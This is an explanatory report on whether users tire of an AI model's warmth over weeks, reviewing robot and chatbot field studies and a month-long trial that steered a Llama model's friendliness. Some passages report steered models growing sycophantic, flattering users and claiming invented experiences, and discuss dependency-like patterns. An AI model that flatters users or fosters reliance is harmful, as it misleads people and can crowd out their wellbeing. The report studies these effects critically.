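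Reis and colleagues objected that nobody gets to know a person by reading a random list of adjectives. In their experiments, pairs of same-sex strangers talked for varying amounts of time. In the first, pairs discussed either two or six topics face to face. The longer people interacted, the more they liked each other, partly because they saw the other person as responsive, felt more comfortable and enjoyed the conversation more, and felt that they knew the other person.

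Norton, Frost and Ariely (2011) replied that these set-ups were very unlike spontaneous everyday contact and likely to favour a positive result. In their response, *In Live Interaction, Does Familiarity Promote Attraction or Contempt?*, Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011) rejected the criticisms but agreed that the field needed one model to cover both sets of findings.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each team defined familiarity. Norton and colleagues measured it by the number of facts participants were given about someone they could not talk to, and some of those facts were unflattering. Reis and colleagues measured it by time spent talking with a partner. People in conversation tend to look for common ground and try to keep things pleasant, whereas someone reading a list of facts only has to judge. Dating is a special case, because expectations are high and people are comparing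 candidates.

The list effect may also not be real. Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025), in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, repeated the trait-list experiment with 801 American undergraduates and found almost no correlation (0.01). They also found no sign that seeing one difference makes people see more, although participants whose first impression was of a difference did like the person less at the end. As in the original study, people expected to like someone more if they knew more about them. Ullrich and colleagues had earlier failed to replicate the list effect too, and Norton and colleagues replied in *Less is often more, but not always*. Horsham and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of liking before and after dates, so that result still stands, but it compared different people before and after. On present evidence, getting to know someone through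 ordinary pleasant contact usually raises liking. Reis and colleagues accept that unpleasant contact lowers it, and cite research in which people came to dislike obnoxious others more as they grew familiar with them.

### Which traits should wear first

For assistants these are predictions, since the people in the studies above were judging words, brands and one another.

On Berlyne's account, a trait should wear thin fastest if it is short, always the same, easy to notice and present in every reply. Opening compliments, stock jokes and closing offers of more help all fit that description. A sensible order of steps or plain wording should last much longer, because users barely notice it and the content around it changes every day. In experiments on mere exposure, liking grows more when a familiar item appears among others than when people see it alone, so varied compliments should wear thin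 more slowly than a single repeated one.

If assistants resemble romantic partners in this respect, Felmlee's findings suggest that the traits with the largest first-meeting effect, *a*, will tend to have the most negative slopes. A developer who chooses the trait that scores best in a single-conversation evaluation would then often choose one that users tire of quickly. The slope should also vary with the user. Reserved users, for example, should tire of an exuberant assistant sooner than exuberant users do.

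An assistant that shows off its wit or keeps mentioning how much it loves a question resembles a self-enhancer. Dufner and colleagues' results suggest that the early advantage of this self-display will fade to roughly nothing without turning into dislike. Condescension is closer to rivalry and should do more damage. Flattery may affect liking differently over time, since users can start to suspect a motive behind it.

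Reis and colleagues' work suggests that users should continue to like traits that respond to what they have just said, and may even come to like them more. Warmth could become more or less likable. When the assistant first told Ruth it was smart to check before the rush, it was responding to something she had done. By the sixtieth morning, it would have said the same thing whatever she typed. A remark that she had ordered less rye than usual might still please her, if she wanted to know.

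Usefulness only partly protects a trait from becoming tiresome, as the people with over-organised partners found. An assistant that adds a checklist to every answer may be thorough but still annoy someone who needs a single number.

A deeper weakness of the comparison with people is that they often lose their charm because others learn more about them or because circumstances change, whereas wear comes from repetition alone. The members of Paulhus's groups may have found out over seven weeks that a confident speaker was arrogant, and a husband's ambition may become a problem only once there are children to collect from school. Users have little to discover about an assistant's compliment, so the research on words and advertisements may be a better guide to it than the research on charmers and spouses, even though charmers are more like an assistant.

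Ruth also has far less at stake than a wife or a member of a discussion group. In Reis and colleagues' experiments, the two people judged each other, which gave both a reason to be agreeable and to enjoy being liked. Ruth doesn't have to win the assistant over, and she can switch to another one in a minute. She might also keep using it every morning while liking it less, because wanting something doesn't always depend on liking it.

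## What social robots and earlier chatbots showed over weeks and months

Long before ChatGPT, researchers left robots and chatbots with people for weeks or months to see whether the people stayed interested. Most of these machines spoke from a script or could handle only a few subjects. Their designers wanted them to be likable, and people often did like them at first. But most of the studies measured how much people used a machine rather than how much they liked it.

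### Robots and children

Takayuki Kanda and colleagues twice took a humanoid robot called Robovie into a Japanese primary school. In the first trial, published in 2004, two Robovies spent two weeks in a corridor near the first- and sixth-grade classrooms, where more than 200 pupils could visit them. The robots could say about 300 sentences in English and recognise about 50 words. Children crowded around them in the first week, but visits dropped sharply in the second week and most of the children lost interest.

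The researchers tested the pupils' English before the trial, after one week and after two. Time spent with a robot in the busy first week did not predict improvement, but time spent in the second week did. Some of the early excitement may have come from being with friends rather than from the robots, since first graders had friends with them for 63% of their time with a robot and sixth graders for 72%.

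Kanda, Sato and colleagues (2007), in *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School*, tried to make children's interest last. This time a single Robovie called children by name, showed more behaviours to those who had spent more time with it, and told regular visitors "secrets" about itself. Kanda's team reported that many of the children kept interacting with it throughout its two months in a classroom. Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023), in *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, give a less positive account of Robovie's time at school, in which interest fell, although towards the end the children made an information board to share what they knew about the robot. The names and secrets may have helped, but the two trials also differed in setting, length and number of robots, so comparing them can't show whether they did.

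*Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children* (Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a later trial in the United States, in which seven children with autism played maths games at home for a month while a small robot called Kiwi gave feedback. Trained annotators watched about three hours of video per child and marked when the child was engaged, which meant paying full attention, responding at once to the robot or asking someone in the room for guidance. On average the children were engaged 65% of the time, but engagement fell over the month in all seven. One child's engagement fell from 82% in the first tenth of the recordings to 19% in the last tenth.

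A change in who took part can't explain this steep fall, because the researchers analysed each child separately, but it is still hard to blame on Kiwi's character. The children may have tired of maths games, or of sitting at a tablet. All seven improved at the reasoning skills the games taught, even with the software adjusting the difficulty to each child. The children were engaged about 70% of the time when the robot had spoken within the past minute, but less than half the time when it had been silent for longer. If Kiwi's manner had been driving them away, its remarks should have lowered their engagement.

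### A receptionist, a rabbit and a barista

Adults have met robots mostly at work and at home. In 2005 Rachel Gockley and colleagues described Valerie, a robot receptionist at Carnegie Mellon University that answered typed questions. To bring people back, writers from the university's drama school gave Valerie a life story that unfolded in phone calls visitors could overhear. After nine months, many people still used the robot every day, but few of their conversations lasted more than 30 seconds.

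Daily traffic in a university lobby can include newcomers as well as regulars, so Valerie's numbers are weak evidence of any one visitor's interest. In *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) also question how much a robot adds if people come back for its changing stories. People can keep following a story without growing fond of the narrator's manner.

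*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) describes a study that placed 70 rabbit-shaped Karotz robots in Dutch homes for up to six months. The researchers collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. People's evaluations of the robot fell at first and then rose with longer use, which the researchers link to the mere exposure effect. This is the reverse of Berlyne's curve, in which liking rises before it falls. One possible reason is that people began with high expectations, and familiarity could improve their opinion of the robot only after they had gotten over their initial disappointment.

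Attrition could also have produced some of the recovery if disappointed owners had stopped answering. In a 2017 paper, De Graaf's team studied why people refused or abandoned the same robots. They advised designers to make robots enjoyable and easy to use so that people take to them in the short term, and useful so that people keep them. That suggests charm matters most in the early weeks. An owner may have no complaint about the rabbit's personality and still put it away in month four because it does nothing she needs.

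Lim and colleagues put a talking robot head in a common room at Heriot-Watt University, connected it to a coffee machine, and let staff and postgraduates order a free drink each day for six weeks. The robot suggested each customer's usual order and made small talk, avoiding topics it had already used with that person. Of the 53 people who signed up, 21 completed both the first and final surveys. Their general attitude to robots barely changed, from 2.39 to 2.40 on a five-point scale where higher scores are more negative.

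The 21 participants who rated the robot at the end gave it an average of 63 out of 100 for likeability. If the other 32 who signed up would have rated it 20 points lower, the average for all 53 would be about 51. Lim and colleagues planned to track likeability during the weeks in between with a short questionnaire after every third coffee, but only eight people ever filled one in, so the study has no usable record of how likeability changed over time.

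### Novelty, weak ability and wear

Researchers usually explain a fall in use by the novelty effect. A simple formula separates the extra interest that newness brings from the interest that lasts:

*I* = *L* + *N* × exp(−*n*/*t*)

Here *I* is interest, *L* is the part that lasts, *N* is the extra interest because the robot is new, *n* is the number of earlier sessions, and *t* sets how slowly the extra interest fades. Suppose a child spends 10 minutes with a robot on the first day, with *L* = 3 minutes, *N* = 7 minutes, and *t* = 5 sessions. The child would spend 5.6 minutes with it after five sessions and 3.1 minutes after twenty.

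The usual evidence for a novelty effect is a quick drop in use that then levels off. This pattern is weak evidence on its own, because exams, holidays or a broken microphone can also reduce use. Comparing new and long-term users on the same day, as Sadeghi and colleagues describe for software, is a better test. Researchers can also change what the robot does and see whether interest returns.

Many studies end before the curve flattens. Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term interactions with social robots*, reviewed 120 studies published over two decades. They counted a study as long-term if the same users met the robot in more than three sessions across three consecutive days. In the example above, 55% of the novelty bonus would still be left at the fourth session. An influential 2013 survey had suggested calling an interaction long-term once users know the robot well enough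 that novelty no longer affects their view of it. That criterion suits a study of wear better but is harder to apply, because nobody can tell in advance when that point will come.

Roboticists also used to speak of a "10-hour barrier". According to Tanaka and colleagues, people typically spent less than ten hours in total with a commercial robot before losing interest. The figure came out of discussions at a 2004 workshop, so it is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

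A novelty effect is easy to confuse with a trait wearing thin. Novelty usually comes from the whole machine rather than from one trait. Two robots in a school corridor will draw a crowd whether they are jolly or solemn, and the crowd will shrink in either case. In the rating model, this is a fall in the baseline *b*. Distinguishing it from wear requires a trial that gives some people the jolly robot and others the solemn one.

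People may also leave because the machine can't do much. Kanda's group thought this happened in its first trial, where the robots raised hopes they couldn't meet and couldn't cope with the children's enthusiasm. A robot that understands 50 words soon runs out of conversation, however pleasant its manner. Lim and colleagues say people used Pleo, a toy dinosaur, less over time because it didn't meet their expectations. Valerie's visitors may have needed only half a minute to get directions to a room.

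Users frustrated by a machine's weak ability will probably complain that it misunderstands them or has nothing new to offer, and return if it improves. Those who are tired of its character will probably keep complaining even when its answers are good. Usage logs don't record either complaint, so the rabbit trial's interviews are more informative about why people stopped than Valerie's traffic is.

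### Mitsuku and Replika

Chatbots have no body, so less of their early appeal should come from how they look and move than is the case with robots. In 2021 Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis published a study in which 118 people each had seven conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot that ran mainly on hand-written rules. After each conversation, participants rated their social attraction to Mitsuku, meaning roughly how much they would like it as a companion. Attraction fell over the three weeks, as did other measures of whether a friendship was forming.

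Croes and Antheunis came closer to measuring wear than most of the robot studies did, because they asked people about liking instead of counting visits. Mitsuku's character stayed the same throughout, but so did its limits, and by the seventh conversation a participant would have run into many of them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of a tiresome personality from that of poor conversational ability, or either one from the chore of a seventh scheduled chat.

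Marita Skjuve and colleagues (2022) studied people who had more reason to persevere. They interviewed 25 new users of Replika, an AI companion app, over 12 weeks. Some users formed relationships they found rewarding, and talked about sensitive subjects as well as everyday ones. Unpredictable behaviour and technical faults held other relationships back or ended them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites this research as evidence that a relationship with an AI takes about a week of regular use to form.

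Differences between the two studies could explain part of the conflict in their results. Skjuve's participants were taking up the companion app Replika, whereas Croes and Antheunis scheduled their participants' conversations with Mitsuku. Replika was also the more capable system, since it already combined scripted lines with a neural language model. And interviews can show that an attachment grew without showing whether a particular habit, such as Replika's constant affection, became less welcome over time.

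The design of Guingrich and Graziano's own study could help separate tiring of a chatbot from tiring of a daily chore. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and surveyed them four times. If people tired of both activities equally, the obligation itself would be the likely cause. However, the study tested whether Replika affected people's social lives, and on average it found no significant effect. With questions about how much people enjoyed each activity, the same design would work well for studying whether a chatbot's personality wears thin.

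### When researchers changed the robot's manner

Nearly all of the studies above gave every participant the same character. A few others, including Timothy Bickmore's experiments on varied dialogue, varied the machine's behaviour and come closer to showing what people were reacting to.

Tanaka and colleagues put QRIO, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot made by Sony, in a nursery at the University of California, San Diego, for 45 sessions over five months. The children were 18 to 24 months old and were free to wander into other rooms. About every two minutes, a human operator sent the robot a suggestion, such as where to walk or when to dance. Afterwards, students who did not know the study's purpose watched 15 randomly chosen sessions and turned a dial to rate how good the interaction looked.

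QRIO used its full range of behaviour for the first 27 sessions, and the ratings rose steadily. At first the robot seemed unresponsive, because children had gone by the time it waved at them. In session 11 the researchers made it giggle as soon as anyone touched its head. This small change helped, and the children began to start games with it.

The researchers then made QRIO predictable for 15 sessions, and the ratings fell sharply. In each of the first six, the robot danced to the same song 20 times in half an hour. Within a session, the quality of the interaction decayed with a time constant of about 3.5 minutes, so roughly 37% of the initial effect was left by then. Each play took about 90 seconds, including the pause, so most of the effect had gone after two or three plays. It made no detectable difference whether the robot performed an expensively choreographed dance or moved in response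 to what its cameras picked up. For the last three sessions the researchers restored QRIO's full repertoire, and the ratings returned to their earlier level.

That recovery is the most useful result in the older literature. Bringing back the old behaviour should not have helped if the children had just tired of QRIO after five months. The children also touched the robot more often in the first and third phases than in the second, so the pattern does not depend on the students' impressions. By the end they touched it where they touched one another, mostly on the hands and arms.

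The researchers varied the robot's whole repertoire, though, not a character trait. A robot that only dances gives a toddler less to do, and 20 plays of one song in half an hour is far more repetition than any assistant's compliment gets. The final phase was also short, and there was no second nursery where QRIO stayed lively throughout for comparison. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people can lose interest within minutes when a machine behaves predictably, even though the same machine holds their interest for months when its behaviour is more varied.

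Memory is another source of variety. In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks had 46 children meet a robot five times over two months. A robot that drew on earlier sessions held the children's interest for longer. Here, too, the researchers changed what the robot could talk about more than they changed its character.

*User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022) compared three versions of a scripted chatbot, written to differ in extraversion, that asked people about their day's stress. The extraverted version used emojis, exclamation marks and stretched words such as "perfecttt", called people by name and said it was looking forward to tomorrow. The introverted version wrote formally, with words like "transpire", and disclosed little about itself. The third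 version was polite and neutral. The 34 British participants used each version on their own phones for four days, in varying orders.

At the end, 21 of the 34 ranked the extravert first, 7 the neutral version and 6 the introvert. Most of those who ranked the extravert first called it the friendliest. Four of those who ranked it lower found it annoying, and others called it overfamiliar or too enthusiastic. One would expect these complaints from people who had tired of the trait, but they came after only four days, and some of these people may have disliked the emojis from the first message.

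People's behaviour did not follow their rankings. Participants wrote about 36 words per stressful event to the neutral bot, 45 to the extravert and 52 to the introvert. Only the difference between the introvert and the neutral bot was statistically reliable, and the researchers report no test of the introvert against the extravert, so the results do not show that people open up more to a quiet bot than to a chatty one. Participants also did not see the introvert as introverted. They scored it 3.32 for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the neutral bot's 3.41 and slightly above the human average of 3.23. Its unusual wording, rather than its personality, may have prompted the fuller answers.

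Felmlee's work on couples suggests that reserved people should have less patience with an exuberant chatbot. Völkel and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of introverted, average and extraverted participants, but found no reliable link between participants' personalities and their wish to talk to any of the bots again. With 34 participants, the study could have missed a small effect. More importantly, participants rated each bot only once, on its fourth day, before moving on to a new one. The study can therefore show which character people preferred after a short acquaintance, but not how their opinion of a bot changed over time.

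More recently, researchers in Chicago schools tested whether a robot teacher needs to pretend to have feelings. Their robots gave children four one-to-one lessons on social and emotional skills over two weeks. Some robots presented themselves as characters with emotions, and others spoke factually about being machines. According to UChicago Computer Science's *How Chicago Robot Tutors Are Teaching SEL Effectively*, the factual robots performed as well or better. Four lessons are too few to reveal a slow decline, but the result counts against the assumption that a robot needs to display emotion to succeed in the early weeks.

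### A coffee robot that could hold a conversation

The older robots' limited conversation may have spoiled their trials, and language models remove much of that weakness. A robot that runs on one can talk about almost anything, so a person who loses interest in the second week has probably not heard everything it can say. In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) tested such a robot in a building at Johns Hopkins University. It made coffee and chatted with customers while they waited, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for most of its replies. Over 12 days it took 148 orders from 108 people.

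Customers talked to the robot much less on return visits. It answered a median of six remarks per order on first visits and 0.5 on return visits. The customer or a companion said at least one thing that it answered in 84% of first visits and 50% of return visits. The Robovie trial found a similar fall in its second week, but this time the robot could hold a conversation.

The comparison between first and return visits doesn't account for several things that could have exaggerated the fall. Only 15 customers came back, and three of them made 22 of the 40 return visits, so a few quiet regulars could account for much of it. The robot made small talk on some days and kept to the order on others, and it happened to keep to the order for the whole third week, when more of the customers would have been returning. People also talked more in groups, with a median of eight answered remarks compared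 with two for customers on their own, and the robot couldn't tell who was speaking.

The robot also had little chance to build on earlier visits, because it identified customers by the email address they typed in and recognised only 16 of the 40 return visits. One regular came on 12 days, typed different gibberish instead of an address each time, and was always greeted as a newcomer. That customer probably found the robot's opening as repetitive as a scripted machine's, even though the robot could have talked about something new each day.

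One explanation for the older results, that people had exhausted what the machine could say, therefore applies less to a fluent assistant, but people can still tire of its repeated manner. An assistant can give Ruth a different flour calculation every morning and still begin with the same compliment. The studies of QRIO with toddlers and of the Chicago pupils suggest that variety and responsiveness matter more for lasting interest than a show of feeling, though both involved children. The rabbit trial suggests that, after the first weeks, adults will judge an assistant mainly by its usefulness, and most assistants are far more useful than the rabbit was.

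Usefulness makes irritation harder to see, because people with a good reason to return will put up with a manner they dislike. On two consecutive days in the third week, one RoboCafé customer ordered a coffee and then turned off the robot's speaker, and both visits count as repeat business in the sales figures. On the second day, the customer told the robot to stop talking, then turned off the volume while it was replying.

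## A month-long experiment with warmer and colder assistants

Few of the robot and chatbot studies changed only the machine's manner, and even fewer repeatedly asked the same people what they thought of it. Kirk and colleagues did both in their month-long trial with British adults, the most direct test so far of whether people tire of an assistant's friendliness. They also asked whether people wanted to keep talking to an assistant they were enjoying less, which researchers can't learn from counting visits.

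### A dial for friendliness

The researchers adjusted the assistant's friendliness by changing numbers inside the model, rather than by giving it written instructions before each conversation. An instruction to be "slightly friendlier" doesn't specify how much friendlier, and a user can undo it by asking for something else.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which engineers add to the model's own list at a chosen layer while the model is running. If *x* is the model's list and *v* is the steering vector, the new list is

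*x* + λ × *v*

where λ (lambda) sets the strength. Suppose the lists have only three numbers, with *x* = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and *v* = (0.4, 0.1, −0.3). At λ = 0.5 the model carries on with (0.4, −0.95, 0.35), and at λ = −0.5 with (0, −1.05, 0.65). At λ = 0 nothing changes.

To find a *v* that controls friendliness, the team built about 16,000 examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a cold one. Training then adjusted *v* until adding it made the friendly replies more probable and subtracting it made the cold ones more probable. Training did not change the model itself, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

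Kirk and colleagues call the trait relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model displays personality, humour and emotion, claims to have lived through things, tells the user more about itself over time and shows that it cares about them. If asked how long to boil an egg, it might joke about its own breakfast and ask how the user slept. A model at the other extreme would give only the number of minutes.

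Before the main trial, 297 people tried the model at different values of λ. They found it friendlier as λ rose, in a nearly linear relationship, and its coherence hardly changed. When simulated users asked for a change of style midway through a conversation, the steered model's friendliness score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only written instructions moved by about four points. Most scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 5% of the unsteered model's, so a participant who preferred a friendly version was probably responding to its manner rather than to greater ability.

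### Twenty conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults in the spring of 2025, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), with about 400 people on each. Below, "warm" means the two positive settings and "cold" the two negative ones. Participants talked to the same version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each of the 20 conversations, they rated the assistant from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. On Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it.

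The experiment also randomly assigned what people talked about and, separately, whether the assistant remembered them. Half chose from a menu of personal topics such as health, careers and relationships. The other half debated British policy proposals with the assistant, which always argued in favour. A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

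### The shrinking lead

Over the 20 sessions, the warm versions' lead over the cold versions in engagingness shrank from 11 points out of 100 to about 4, or by 0.36 points a session. The warm versions' ratings fell by about 3 points, while the cold versions' ratings rose by slightly more.

These figures don't fit perfectly with others in the same paper. A lead that shrinks steadily from 11 to 4 averages about 7.5, but Kirk and colleagues give the month's average lead as 5.4 points for engagingness and 7.4 for likeability. Either way, the warm versions start ahead and lose ground, but the exact size of their lead is somewhat uncertain.

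The projected crossing near session 32 depends on the researchers' model, which assumes the same change at every session. Other curves also start at 11 and pass through 4.2 at the twentieth session, and they end up in very different places:

| Shape of the lead (illustrative) | Session 1 | Session 10 | Session 20 | Session 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 11 | 7.8 | 4.2 | −10.2 |
| Fades towards zero | 11 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
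| Levels off at 3 points | 11 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

After using the assistants every weekday for three months, people would clearly prefer the cold versions if the warm ones' lead kept falling in a straight line, but would still prefer the warm ones if the lead leveled off. The two curves differ by only about 1.5 points at session 10, and the estimate of the average lead over the whole month is itself uncertain by about 2 points either way. A longer trial could distinguish the curves much more easily than further analysis of this one.

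Unlike engagement ratings, helpfulness ratings for the warm and cold versions stayed stable relative to each other over the month, with averages within a quarter of a point. Boredom with a daily chore should have made the cold versions less engaging too, but they became more engaging, so participants seem to have tired of the friendliness in particular.

Personal topics lost their appeal in much the same way. In the first session, people who discussed their own lives found the assistant 2.7 points more engaging than people who debated policy, but this lead shrank by 0.22 points a session. At that rate it would have disappeared by about session 13, well before the trial ended, and the two groups did not differ reliably over the whole month. Friendliness and personal talk both improved the first conversation but helped less afterwards. Felmlee's work on couples would suggest this pattern, though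 two features are limited evidence for it.

### How much friendliness

With five strengths, the researchers could draw a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with the dose. Averaged over the month, ratings rose from the cold settings to a peak at +0.5 and were lower at +1. Garbled replies can't easily explain the drop, because the model was coherent at full strength in the earlier test with 297 people. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. For example, a user may enjoy an assistant's jokes but feel uncomfortable when it reminisces about a holiday.

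The curve averages the whole month together, so it can't show whether moderate friendliness loses its appeal over time. When the researchers estimated change over time, they assumed it varied with strength in a straight line, so their model could not have detected a particular setting that held its appeal. On that assumption, the published slopes imply that engagingness fell by about 0.11 points a session at +0.5 and 0.23 at +1, and hardly changed for the unsteered model. Establishing whether the moderate version loses its appeal more slowly than the strong one would require estimating a separate slope for each version, which takes more participants than comparing averages does.

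Commercial assistants are near the peak. The team had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched a strength of 0.27. On the same straight-line assumption, an assistant at that strength would lose about one point over 20 sessions. That average loss is very small, but it could hide a minority of users who are thoroughly fed up.

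### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

Liking something and wanting more of it usually go together, but research on addiction shows that people can keep seeking an experience that pleases them less and less. Kirk and colleagues used several measures to look for a milder form of this.

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week," which the researchers treat as a measure of separation distress. Agreement was 6 points higher on average for the warm versions than for the cold ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones.

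Most of the rise came in the last week, which makes it harder to interpret. Participants could expect to be back on Monday after each of the first three Fridays, but on the fourth they were losing the assistant for good. Their sadness could have jumped that day even if no attachment had been building up over the month.

The warm versions also scored 10 points higher on perceived understanding, which combines how much people feel connected to the AI, feel understood by it and feel that it knows what is on their minds. These ratings declined over the month, even as sadness at parting increased. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, by contrast, closeness grew.

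To get a measure that didn't depend on questionnaires, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down. Participants could have a last conversation to say goodbye or finish at once. Both choices paid the same, but saying goodbye took longer. In all, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported far more sadness (66 out of 100) than those who left (36). The moderately friendly version received the most goodbyes, but the coldest also received many, and the warm and cold versions did not differ reliably overall. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about the assistant afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the other versions.

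Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation. This is based on an odds ratio of 2.02, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one conversation, so the month-long group was closer to one and a half times as likely. The comparison is also among the weakest in the study, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. People willing to sign up for a month of daily chats may already be fonder of chatbots.

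Random assignment does support the finding about future demand. At the end of the month, participants who had talked to a warm version rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to a cold one, after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. Among people who had only one conversation, the researchers found no reliable difference a month later.

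The team then estimated two slopes for each person, one for liking (likeability and engagingness combined) and one for wanting (the Friday sadness rating), and sorted people by whether each slope was positive or negative.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less. But 59% of participants came to like their assistant more over the month, so a falling average for the warm versions doesn't mean that all their users were tiring of them.

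The 23% is also smaller than the 28% expected if liking and wanting were unrelated, since liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68% (0.41 × 0.68 ≈ 0.28). For most participants, the two moved in the same direction. The sorting also ignores the size of each change, so a participant whose liking fell slightly counts the same as one who came to detest the assistant.

Friendliness made it more common for people to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a warm assistant instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. Taken with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of about 25% with a warm assistant and 21% with a cold, formal one. The gap was wider between a warm assistant that discussed people's lives and a cold one that debated policy, with one extra case for every 11 people, or roughly 27% against 18%.

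Some accounts of the trial use stronger language than these numbers support. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), the summary of a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, calls the findings "addiction-like patterns". But addiction usually means more than sadness at a parting. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. None of the studies established true attachment or behavioural addiction. The review defines problematic use as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that severe dependency involves more than they observed.

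Even "attachment" may be too strong a word. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) suggests comparing people's responses to their own robot with their responses to one that differs only in its history with them. In the trial, the researchers could have offered some participants a farewell with an identical assistant they had never spoken to. If they had accepted as often as the others, the goodbyes would have been better evidence of manners or curiosity than of a bond with a particular assistant.

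### Continued use and continued approval

If wanting can rise while liking falls, a company can't assume that users who keep coming back still like the assistant's manner. Someone in the 23% might look like one of the happiest customers on a chart of daily use. The 14% who liked the assistant more without wanting it more could use it less and look dissatisfied. The company would also have to ask users what they think to interpret its usage figures.

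The trial supports this only indirectly. Participants attended on a required schedule, so we don't know whether the sadder ones would have chosen to open an app more often. The warm versions also still scored higher on engagingness than the colder ones in the last session. People were drawn to something they liked less than before, which is milder than being drawn to something they had come to dislike.

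People might also keep using an assistant that does little for their well-being. Right after a conversation, participants with a warm version felt better than those with a cold one by 2.5 points out of 100, but the improvement from warm conversations shrank with repetition. After a month, the researchers detected no difference between the two groups in emotional or social health. They suggest that heavy use may do harm mainly by crowding out healthier activities.

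A later experiment found some evidence that AI use crowds out socialising. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time socialising, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. But 84% of participants had mostly used AI for productivity, and some said they asked other people for help while they were without it. The experiment removed the assistant altogether, so it can't show whether a colder one would have had the same effect.

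*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Continued companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because these users spent less time with other people. However, users chose whether to keep using the app, so unhappy people may have been more likely to stay. Only 439 answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for the 743 who didn't answer, but this can't reveal what those people thought of their companions.

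### Why memory made little difference

Half of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had an assistant with memory. GPT-4o summarised each conversation, and the steered model received the summaries before the next one, so it could bring up the user's worries, its own earlier advice and details it had given about itself. When the researchers asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, the average answer was 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the assistant.

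This counts against two explanations for the shrinking lead. If people had tired of reintroducing themselves every day, memory should have kept the assistant engaging for longer. If stored facts had made the assistant steadily more flattering, as Jain and colleagues found with some models, memory should have sped up any irritation. The simpler conclusion is that neither effect mattered much over four weeks, though the two could have cancelled out.

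The warm versions may also have made real memory less noticeable. Among participants whose assistant had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one did. Memory did have some small effects, such as making the assistant seem 3 points more like a friend than a tool. But a month of short chats on set topics gives an assistant little to remember. One that had remembered Ruth's suppliers and her bad Mondays for a year could save her real effort, and she might then put up with more from it.

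### How far the result carries

The trial's biggest limitation is that it can't show which habit people tired of. The steering vector increased jokes, displays of emotion, invented experiences, declarations of concern and sycophancy all at once. On a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, settings slightly beyond those used in the trial. Participants may have tired of being agreed with while still enjoying the jokes, so the result doesn't establish that humour was the problem. Testing separate vectors for humour, praise and self-disclosure would settle this, but it would require a much larger trial.

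The model was old and small even by the standards of 2025. Kirk and colleagues needed one whose internal numbers they could access, which ruled out the leading commercial systems. A weaker model probably starts repeating its jokes and sympathetic phrases sooner, which would exaggerate how much its personality wears thin. But a stronger model might be more charming at first and then lose more of its appeal, so the study could also understate the effect.

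The researchers paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. About 91% of those who had a first conversation stayed to the end, and dropout did not depend on the version, so the ratings suffer little from the attrition that distorts commercial data. However, participants picked a subject from a menu and talked about it for a few minutes because that was the task, not because they had a problem to solve. Jokes might grate sooner on someone who is trying to fix a spreadsheet before a meeting than on someone whose conversation has no other purpose.

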